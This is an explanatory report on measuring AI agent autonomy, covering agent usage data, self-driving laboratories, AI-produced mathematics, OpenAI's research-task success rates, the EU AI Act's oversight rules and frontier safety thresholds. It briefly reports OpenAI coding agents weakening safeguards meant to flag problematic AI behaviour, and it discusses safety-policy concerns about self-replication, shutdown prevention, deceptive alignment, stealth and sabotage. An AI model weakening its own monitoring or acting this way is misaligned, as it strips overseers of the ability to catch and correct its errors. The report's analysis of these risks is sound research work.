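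Anthropic also had Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. The risk score is 1 if nothing would happen were the action to go wrong, and 10 if it could cause substantial harm. The autonomy score is low when the agent seems to follow explicit instructions and high when it operates independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
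|---|---|---|
| Planting hidden code to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Routine checks that a system is still running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The routine checks get the same autonomy score as the attempt to steal keys, although a very simple program could do them.

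Having a model assign the scores made it possible to cover almost a million calls without anyone reading them, but it has several drawbacks:

- **No fixed criteria.** Anthropic left the scores to Claude's general judgement and regards them as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements. A different model might score the same calls differently, so a change over time could come from the judge.
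- **Missing context.** Claude sees one call and what preceded it. It can't tell whether a trade really took place, and Anthropic thinks many of the apparent thefts were security tests.
- **Averages.** One disastrous trade could disappear in a group with an average risk of 2.2, and Anthropic leaves out groups with too few calls or customers.
- **Shared blind spots.** Claude is judging actions that Claude took. If it fails to recognise that some kind of action is dangerous, it may both take the action and give it a low score. Anthropic compared the classifications with internal data where it could, but it could not inspect the customers' data by hand.

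### Could the models handle more autonomy?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It contrasts METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours with the longest turns in Claude Code, which lasted 42 minutes.

The five hours are how long a person would need, and the 42 minutes are how long Claude actually ran, so the difference between them doesn't show how much autonomy users leave unused. If Claude worked eight times as fast as a person, it would do 5.6 hours of human work in a 42-minute turn, and the gap would disappear. The figures also come from different points in their distributions. Agents fail half the time on five-hour tasks, while only one turn in a thousand runs longer than 42 minutes, whether or not the work is any good. Anthropic says in a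 footnote that it doesn't try to reason across the two figures, but it says in the main text that together they suggest users allow less autonomy than the models can handle.

Anthropic has two better arguments. First, the longest turns grew steadily between October and January without jumping when new models came out, so something other than capability must have contributed, such as growing trust. This shows that users could have let the earlier models run for longer, but not that the results would have been as good. Improvements to the product could also have caused the steady rise.

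The second argument is based on how Anthropic's own staff used Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic released stronger models during those months, which would both raise the success rate and reduce the need to intervene. Autonomy could therefore have been keeping up with capability, with no overhang. The success rate also depends on Claude's own judgment of which tasks succeeded.

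A convincing test would give the same model the same tasks and randomly vary how much users have to approve, but Anthropic reports no such experiment. The nearest recent evidence is about the quality of models' work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for employees. The models in Anthropic's study are much older, so they probably couldn't have done that kind of work unsupervised. But giving an agent more freedom can be reasonable even if it isn't as good as an employee, as long as someone checks its work at the end.

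How much freedom to give an agent depends a lot on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person two hours and an agent has a 50% chance of doing it. If checking the result takes 20 minutes and the person redoes the failures, delegation takes 80 minutes of the person's time on average and saves 40. If checking takes 70 minutes, delegation takes 130 minutes on average, 10 more than doing the task without the agent, even though the agent's time horizon is the same. METR says that some work, where errors matter and are hard to spot, needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating.

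Newer data from OpenAI come closer to a fair comparison, because they measure delegated tasks by how long they would take a person. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, whose weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 80.6% of a sample of individual users had delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than 30 minutes, and 25.6% had delegated one that would take more than eight hours, a share that had grown nearly tenfold since January.

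A model estimated these lengths, and the sample included only people who let OpenAI train on their data. One long request is also weak evidence of a person's usual habits, and the figures include requests whether or not Codex completed them. They still suggest that a sizeable minority already delegate tasks that even a strong model, by METR's estimates, has a substantial chance of failing. If so, any overhang is probably smallest among these users. An overhang is more plausible among people new to Claude Code, who by default have to approve even the simplest action.

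## Autonomous research in laboratories and mathematics

A coding agent normally works on a task that somebody has already chosen and described, but a researcher also has to decide what is worth finding out. Research can be divided into four parts: choosing the problem, forming ideas about it, carrying out the work and checking the result. A machine can do one of these on its own while people do the rest, so a claim of "autonomous research" means little unless it specifies who did which part.

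An early example is Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously, though King led the project and so isn't a neutral judge of its importance. People chose the problem and gave Adam the relevant biology in formal logic. Adam then formed competing hypotheses about what certain genes do, chose experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Adam's builders confirmed its conclusions with their own experiments, done by hand.

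### How a self-driving laboratory works

Adam's successor, Eve, looked for drugs. It relied less on explicit hypotheses and more on searching efficiently through a large number of compounds, and King considers it the model for what people now call self-driving laboratories. These repeat a cycle:

1. Software predicts the results of experiments that nobody has done yet.
2. It chooses the next experiment and translates it into instructions for the equipment.
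3. Robots carry out the experiment and measure the result.
4. The software updates its predictions and chooses again.

Suppose a laboratory wants to find the furnace temperature that gives the highest yield of a compound (the numbers are invented). Its model predicts a yield of 60% at 700°C, give or take 2 points, and 55% at 800°C, give or take 15. One common rule adds the uncertainty to the prediction, which gives 62 for 700°C and 70 for 800°C. The system therefore tries 800°C, even though the predicted yield is lower there, because that prediction is less certain and the actual yield might be much higher. If the yield is 40%, the model lowers its predictions for similar temperatures, and the next experiment will probably be closer to 700°C.

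Nobody has to approve these choices, but people picked the compound, the temperature range and the measure of success. This kind of closed loop is Level 3 on King's six-level scale of scientific autonomy.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: None | Calculations and searches on request | Everything else |
| 1: Task | One limited task, such as analysing data | Define the task and interpret the result |
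| 2: Workflow | Several linked tasks, perhaps including proposals for experiments | Select, approve and pass on information repeatedly |
| 3: Closed loop | Chooses, runs and analyses experiments on a set question | Set the goal, the possible actions and the limits |
| 4: Research programme | Forms its own secondary questions and hypotheses within a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources and points for review |
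| 5: Open-ended | Identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | Take no part in the discovery |

The upper levels depend mostly on who chooses the problem. According to King, today's systems usually work in fields people have chosen, with instruments and permitted actions largely fixed in advance, and they rarely decide which problems matter.

King also wants researchers to report autonomy separately from reliability and the importance of the results, since a Level 3 system could make a major discovery while a Level 5 system produces rubbish. A laboratory can reach Level 3 by analysing its own experiments, even if the analysis is poor.

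### The dispute over A-Lab

The best-known dispute about a self-driving laboratory was mainly about the quality of the analysis. In November 2023, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had made 41 novel compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

The targets came from calculations of which compounds should be stable. Software trained on published papers suggested recipes, based on how chemists had made similar materials. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and took X-ray measurements, and other software identified the product from the X-ray pattern. If less than half of the product was the target compound, an algorithm used the results so far to choose another recipe. The recipes based on the literature produced 35 of the 41 compounds, and the algorithm's recipes produced the other six.

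Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon questioned the X-ray analysis in public. In a 2024 paper in *PRX Energy*, he, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and several colleagues examined all the reported products and found no new materials.

Palgrave, Schoop and their colleagues had two main objections. One was that the software had matched the X-ray patterns to the predicted compounds so poorly that the data often didn't establish what A-Lab had made. The other was that the predictions ignored disorder. In the predicted crystals, each element had its own positions, but in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random. The critics thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered materials that chemists already knew. An ordered crystal normally produces extra peaks in the X-ray pattern, so a careful analyst can often tell it from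 a disordered one.

Ceder replied that he was confident in the quality of A-Lab's output and that the work was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better. His reply is a fair defence of the robots, which ran for 17 days and made a lot of material, but a much weaker defence of the claim that the materials were "novel", because that claim depended on how well the samples were analysed.

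Poor checking also affects the choice of the next experiment. A-Lab chose each new recipe based on its analysis of what the last one had produced, so a wrong identification could make it abandon a good recipe or stop at a bad one. King's table of scientific AI systems lists A-Lab's primary limitation as the kind of material it can handle, but the dispute suggests that A-Lab's analysis was a more serious limitation. King recommends that other laboratories independently reproduce the results of such systems, which would catch some of these errors.

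### A scale for mathematics

Mathematicians can check some results much more reliably than chemists can. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. But most proofs are still written in ordinary language, and only a few specialists may be able to judge whether a new one is correct or interesting.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, argue that this makes it easy to exaggerate what AI has done. They propose giving each result a letter for autonomy and a number for mathematical significance. (This is Tony Feng, a mathematician who worked on the project at Google DeepMind, not the Feng who helped devise the five user roles for AI agents.)

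| Grade | Who produced the core mathematics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | People, with minor help from AI | The authors replaced their own proof with one from an AI because they preferred it |
| C | People and AI, both in essential ways | An AI outlined a strategy and two mathematicians turned it into a proof |
| A | AI, with no essential human intervention | An AI calculated a family of constants called eigenweights |

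The numbers run from 0 to 4. Level 0 results would suit a student exercise, and Level 1 results are new but too slight for a professional paper. Level 2 covers results that a reputable journal would publish, Level 3 is for results that belong in the five most prestigious general journals, and Level 4 is for landmarks such as the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Tony Feng and his colleagues grade all three examples in the table at Level 2. They warn that this level includes most of what professional mathematicians write, so an AI with an "A2" result isn't necessarily as capable as a professional.

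The eigenweights paper came from Aletheia, an agent based on Google's Gemini model. One part of Aletheia writes a solution, another checks it for mistakes and a third revises it, until the checker accepts the solution or the agent gives up. A mathematician asked it about one class of cases, got a correct answer, and then asked about two more. Tony Feng and colleagues list who contributed what in a short "human-AI interaction card", which they publish with the full prompts and answers.

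The letter grades therefore don't account for who chose the problem. The eigenweights result gets an A even though people posed every question, which had come up in their earlier research. An H can also hide an important contribution by the AI. If a conversation with an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea, but the AI doesn't state it, the result still gets an H.

Someone also has to decide which results to publish. Three of the project's papers grew out of successes in a wider test on research problems, and the AI made no progress alone on most of those problems. The grades cover only the successes, so they don't measure how rare those successes were.

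### What 700 open problems showed about checking

A more systematic test gives a better idea of how often Aletheia succeeded. In December 2025, Tony Feng and his colleagues ran it on 700 problems from a website that collects questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them marked as open. Aletheia returned 212 answers that it considered potentially correct. Mathematicians were able to mark 200 of these as right or wrong:

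- **137 were fundamentally flawed.**
- **50 were correct but pointless,** because Aletheia had read the question in a way Erdős clearly did not intend, often one that made it trivial.
- **13 answered the intended question.** For five of these, Aletheia had found a solution that was already in print, and for another four, people later found one.

The remaining four appeared to be the first solutions to all or part of a problem. Tony Feng and his colleagues graded three of them A0 and one A1. One of the rediscovered solutions was to a problem nearly identical to one in a 2012 exam for Chinese high school students. Feng and his colleagues conclude that many Erdős problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them.

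Aletheia finished its part in about a week. Mathematicians then needed until 21 December to narrow down the candidates before specialists could examine the remaining ones and search the literature. The AI proposed and developed the ideas, but its checker approved more than two wrong answers for every technically correct one, and only people could tell which of the correct answers were valuable.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement is the one mathematicians care about. Lean therefore can't solve the problem of the 50 pointless answers.

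Aletheia did better on First Proof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' own unpublished research. It solved six, according to most of the experts consulted, and returned nothing for the other four. This result combined two versions of the agent, the first of which solved four problems and the second five. Only the first version solved one of the problems, which the second misread, and only the second solved two others. A user with both sets of answers would have needed an expert to choose between them.

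OpenAI also entered, and experts accepted five of its solutions. The company said people had given its model some guidance but didn't disclose what it was, so outsiders can't tell whether the solutions should be graded A or C for autonomy.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in a 129-page paper in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof. Claude wrote the proof in Lean in 11 days, working "largely autonomously", and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

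People played a larger part than that phrase suggests. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, chose the problem, and the main mathematical ideas came from Wiles and others. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, adds that the dozens of agents needed direction from a researcher and a platform called Prove2Me, which Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. In early attempts, the agents lost track of one another's work. Prove2Me keeps a map of how each statement breaks down into smaller ones, so an agent can look up which pieces are ready to work on.

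The agents did almost all the writing, and Lean checked it. This work is hard to place on the scale for mathematics, which was built for discoveries and has no good way to credit an AI for making an old result more certain. Wiles's proof of the theorem gets a 4, but the new version might get a 0 because it establishes nothing that mathematicians did not already believe. The autonomy grade could be an H if the core content is the ideas, which people supplied, or an A if it is the 13 million lines of Lean.

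In November, Anthropic tried again with an early version of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. 1,000 agents worked for 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or steering from a researcher. One agent assigned work to the other 999, and they shared notes through an ordinary database. They used a third as much text as the first team, and their proof was one seventh as long.

The second team was completely autonomous if measured by the number of interventions, apart from 19 automatic messages that told the lead agent how much time was left and encouraged it to continue. But it started with more help than the first team. Anthropic gave the agents a list of 60 statements to prove, which marked out a route to the theorem, along with a one-sentence sketch of the argument, the necessary definitions and 47 results that the first team had already proved. A researcher who divides up a problem beforehand doesn't have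 to intervene as much later. Russell and Norvig judge autonomy by how much a system relies on knowledge its designer built in, so by their standard this help would make the team less autonomous, even though no one steered it afterward.

The experiment is still good evidence that a very large team of agents can organise itself for more than a day. It can't show how much the list of statements mattered, because Anthropic changed the model, the number of agents, the tools and the starting material all at once.

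### Two new theorems

The other two results are new mathematics. On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of objects called class groups. Radar Digital reported that month that a team of AI agents did the work under Carlo Pagano's guidance, and that a computer checked the main theorems. Pagano is also one of the mathematicians who proposed the scale.

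This is an A if Pagano's "guidance" was only choosing the conjecture and telling the agents to keep going, and a C if he suggested an approach they would otherwise have missed. A few lines in an interaction card would show which it was.

A month earlier, a startup called Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. The conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions, an ordinary computer can find the answer on most inputs without needing exponentially more readings of the data than a quantum computer. That November, The Quantum Insider reported that the company's system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, wrote that Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had gone through and understood it.

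This looks more like an A because the main argument seems to have come from the system, although the length of a run doesn't show what people had prepared for it. People had chosen the problem, which had been well known for years. I expect specialists would put the result at Level 3. In February, Tony Feng and his colleagues knew of no autonomous result close to that level, so the upper half of the scale may have come into use sooner than its creators expected.

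Checking proofs by computer has become more important as AI produces more mathematics. In October, OpenAI released a large collection of results from an internal model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others.

### Can an AI choose its own problems?

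People chose the problem in each of these cases, but this isn't true of all AI mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes some cases in which algorithms formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with minimal human intervention.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) distinguishes several possible meanings of "autonomous discovery" in mathematics. An AI could start from everything mathematicians know and go beyond it. It could start from only the basic axioms and try to rediscover the rest, much as the program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules. Or it could follow whatever it found interesting, which might lead to a separate "AI mathematics" that people already knew or didn't care about.

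It is easy to write a program that produces endless new conjectures, but nearly all of them will be dull. To set its own research goals well, an AI has to predict what other researchers will find useful, and so far only those researchers can judge whether it has succeeded.

Scales for AI-assisted research treat this step differently. At the highest level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a person still brings an idea and outlines a plan, and the agent then runs experiments for hours or days. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open AI model for mathematics and search, uses a scale on which a Level 4 AI plans and carries out work towards goals that people have set. At Level 5, the highest level, the AI also identifies the goals. The model's developers rated the tasks in their own project between Levels 2 and 4, with much more autonomy in execution than in design. These ratings are the developers'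 own impressions, but rating each task separately makes sense because the ratings varied so much.

### How often OpenAI's agents finish research tasks

OpenAI has better data on the same question because it can observe hundreds of researchers delegating work to agents every day. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) explains the method. An AI classifier reviews the tasks researchers give to coding agents, estimates how long a person would have needed, looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded, and records whether anyone had to intervene.

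OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a sequel published on 18 November, used an updated version of the method and estimated how often agents finished tasks with no human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving. Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. It has to be fast as well as correct and work across many machines, which may be why agents succeed at it less often.

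OpenAI cautions that the improvement since March may partly reflect what researchers chose to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 40% of easy tasks and 6% of hard ones. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 23%. If they learn to delegate only the easy ones, it rises to 40%, even though the agents haven't improved. Delegation could also bias the rate downward, because people who trust their agents more may give them harder work. Models did get much better in those seven months, so I doubt that delegation explains most of the change, but the data can't separate the two effects.

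Tasks with unclear outcomes are another source of error. The September figures exclude them, and if the November ones do too, the true success rate could be quite different. For example, if the classifier couldn't judge 30 of every 100 tasks, a 46% success rate among the other 70 would mean about 32 known successes, and the real total could be anywhere from 32 to 62.

In these figures, a task also counts as a failure to work alone if the agent needed any help, even if the help was brief and the result was good. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that needs one correction may still save its user most of a day.

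### Who does which part of AI research

OpenAI's September report divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents were doing more in every phase by August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of what they wrote. OpenAI said that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system. It also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

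It is now less clear whether the ideas come from people or AI. The Rundown AI reports that researchers interviewed for the November report credited people with those ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI asked about. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. They still complained about the agents' research judgement, but one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

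Anthropic instead measures the share of its own research work that Claude leads. Claude counts as leading if it completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. It led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though Claude supplied some of the ratings. The 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate.

Both companies have more reason to keep humans in charge of checking than of any other part of the work. OpenAI's agents perform best at monitoring training runs, but they still fail at about one in five of those tasks. In an October incident report, OpenAI said that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. An agent that weakens monitoring makes its own later mistakes harder to find, whereas a false result in a mathematics manuscript may do no harm before someone finds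 the error.

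## Autonomy as a threshold in EU law and AI companies' safety rules

AI companies measure how much of their own research AI can do partly because their safety rules would require stronger safeguards for a model that could replace their researchers. The European Union also uses autonomy to decide which systems its rules cover, but its threshold is low enough to include an email spam filter.

### How little autonomy the EU requires

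The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines an AI system in Article 3(1) as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system must also have explicit or implicit objectives and infer from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, text or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. It may adapt after release but doesn't have to.

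Most of this wording matches a definition that the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, revised in 2023, but the OECD doesn't make autonomy a condition. It defines an AI system by its objectives, inference and outputs, and adds in a separate sentence that systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". A system with no autonomy could arguably be an AI system under the OECD's definition but not the EU's.

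This difference hardly matters in practice, because the EU's condition is easy to meet. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, requires only "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret this as excluding only systems designed to work entirely under manual control. A system still qualifies if a person types in every input, as long as nobody controls the output by hand or specifies it exactly. A program that calculates a risk score from symptoms a doctor enters has enough autonomy, although the American Medical Association would class it as merely augmentative.

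Readers can use the Commission's examples to check which condition separates AI from other software. The second column of the table applies the Commission's test for autonomy, and the third gives the Commission's classification.

| Software | Enough autonomy? | AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | Yes | Yes |
| Early medical expert system built from doctors' knowledge | Yes | Yes |
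| Chess program that searches moves and scores them by a fixed formula | Yes | No |
| Satellite system that uses machine learning to allocate bandwidth | Yes | No |
| Forecast that tomorrow will match last week's average temperature | Yes | No |
| Ordinary spreadsheet | Arguably | No |

In the EU's definition of an AI system, the autonomy condition probably excludes very few systems that the inference condition doesn't already exclude. If a system infers how to produce its output, nobody has specified that output exactly, so the system also meets the autonomy condition. The Commission calls autonomy a necessary condition, but also writes that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand".

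The requirement to infer mostly determines which systems the EU definition covers, and it is closer to Russell and Norvig's idea of autonomy than the EU's own autonomy condition is. They attributed little autonomy to a chess program that relies on its designers' knowledge, and the Commission excludes such a program because it applies predefined rules. The match is incomplete, since the Commission accepts expert systems, which also depend on knowledge that people wrote down.

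Inference doesn't clearly separate AI from other software either. The Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI but refers elsewhere to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". It excludes the satellite system, which can adjust itself, because the machine learning only helps it do an established job more efficiently. It also treats many years of established use as a sign that software does no more than basic data processing. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

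### Human oversight from December 2027

The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems that meet the definition to face no requirements under the Act. The strictest rules apply to prohibited practices and to "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their use. Recruitment is one high-risk use, so an AI agent that screens job applications would be covered.

Article 14 requires the maker of such an agent to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy, which gives the word more practical effect than it has in the definition. The people responsible must be able to:

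- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

The employer must assign oversight of the agent to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Nobody has to approve each decision, so a recruiter who is on the loop may be enough. A recruiter who is aware of over-reliance may still accept whatever the agent recommends. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

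None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date as 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into other products, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines first.

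The Commission's guidelines on the definition distinguish recommendations from decisions, which matters for AI agents even though the guidelines don't treat them as a separate category. A recommendation becomes a decision if the system applies it automatically. The screening agent makes recommendations when it ranks applicants for a recruiter, and decisions when it emails the rejections itself. The recruiter may be unable to reverse the output once an email is sent, so the maker would probably need to build in a delay or an approval step before irreversible actions.

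### From "model autonomy" to narrower thresholds

AI companies set a much higher threshold for autonomy in their own safety policies. In them, a developer names dangerous capabilities and explains what it will do if a model acquires them. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy.

The first versions of the companies' safety rules treated autonomy itself as a danger. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to obtain money and computing power, copy itself and overcome obstacles without help. OpenAI's first framework, published that December, had a category called "model autonomy". Its highest level combined three different abilities: surviving and replicating without much human direction, stealing the model's own weights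 (the numbers that make up a trained model), and doing AI research alone. Google DeepMind's first framework followed in May 2024. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI rules, lists "Autonomy" as one of the framework's domains, alongside machine-learning research.

All three companies have since dropped the general category. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI that could greatly speed up AI development, because such a model might lead to advances too fast for anyone to evaluate. Anthropic also reduced autonomous replication to a "checkpoint", which would prompt further tests but wouldn't automatically require safeguards. It had concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, didn't justify the stronger protections.

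The checkpoint used software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By METR's estimates, the best models completed tasks of that length about half the time by late 2025, when people were mostly using them to write ordinary code. A threshold at that level would have been a poor indicator of catastrophic risk.

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI separated "tracked" categories, which have established safety procedures, from "research" categories, which it doesn't yet understand or can't test well enough. AI self-improvement became a tracked category and autonomous replication a research category. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) lists evading safeguards and preventing shutdown among the other research topics, so the "research" label doesn't imply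 that OpenAI considers replication harmless.

AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* describes the February 2025 version as covering misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, combines misalignment with machine-learning research. It also introduces "tracked capability levels", including one for a model's stealth (its ability to avoid detection) and situational awareness (its ability to understand its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested).

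Narrower categories are an improvement because they describe how the harm would happen. An agent that works alone for days on a harmless spreadsheet might score as high on a general measure of autonomy as one that is copying itself to stolen servers. But narrower categories can leave some capabilities out. Self-replication by itself, for example, no longer triggers a fixed set of safeguards under Anthropic's policy or OpenAI's April 2025 framework.

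### What counts as automating AI research

Each company now has one threshold for replacing researchers and another for speeding up progress. The table shows OpenAI's higher level, "Critical", from its April 2025 framework. OpenAI (2026) still called that framework the foundation of its approach in May. The Google DeepMind thresholds come from version 3.0, published in September 2025.

| Company | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress | What crossing triggers |
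|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI | More security, monitoring and outside review, with a delay only in some cases |
| OpenAI | An agent outperforms human research scientists | A new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
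| Google DeepMind | A model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | AI progress speeds up substantially compared with the past | Tighter security and a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risks are acceptable |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives an example of doubling the rate of AI progress. If developers normally triple their computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient in a year, the effective scale of AI grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, so the scale would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

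The observed rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut yearly growth from 9-fold to 3-fold, but AI systems doing research kept it at 9-fold. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, since 9-fold growth is two successive 3-fold increases, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It reasons that a steady trend may continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. This is a reasonable way to define an explosion, but a company could depend on AI for half its progress and still be below this part of the threshold.

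The thresholds for progress also give late warning, because nobody can confirm that progress has doubled until it has. The thresholds for replacing researchers could give earlier notice, but they require a judgement about everything a researcher does, including choosing problems and recognising bad results.

OpenAI also has a lower level, "High", which a model reaches if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI's success rates for delegated research tasks don't establish whether its agents are that useful. The *Preparedness Framework* bars OpenAI from releasing a model at this level until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

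The wording leaves a lot open to interpretation. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on an online forum, objects that OpenAI never defines the safeguards it would require at the Critical level. It also calls for a criterion for "superhuman" research ability, because AI already outperforms people at some narrow research tasks.

Anthropic has weakened the link between its thresholds and its actions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. These plans include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for problems. The company promises to delay development only in limited circumstances,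 such as when it clearly leads its competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

Anthropic's reason is that if one company paused, less careful developers could take the lead. This is a real problem, but it also means that reaching the threshold may not lead to a pause.

Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, along with a moderate capacity for autonomous action and deception. Such a system could sabotage something important, such as the training of its successor. A model could therefore cross this threshold without becoming more capable if Anthropic gave it wider access. The autonomy a model is given also affects reporting, because Anthropic's risk reports must cover any internal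 model deployed for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

### How companies decide that a model is below the threshold

Companies generally make these judgements themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, which was its lower research threshold at the time. But it said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage. Two weeks later it rewrote its safety policy. The current version has no threshold for entry-level research, only the much higher one for replacing the entire research staff or doubling the rate of progress.

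Outside tests have also become less informative. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR couldn't establish a limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it had chosen poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR wanted more time and information to make a confident assessment.

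OpenAI's assessments get uneven outside scrutiny. According to the forum critique, the system card for GPT-5.5, which reports the model's safety tests, named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance, but none for self-improvement. OpenAI later announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. Treating uncertainty as a warning is more cautious than waiting for proof that a model is dangerous, and it would suit self-improvement too.

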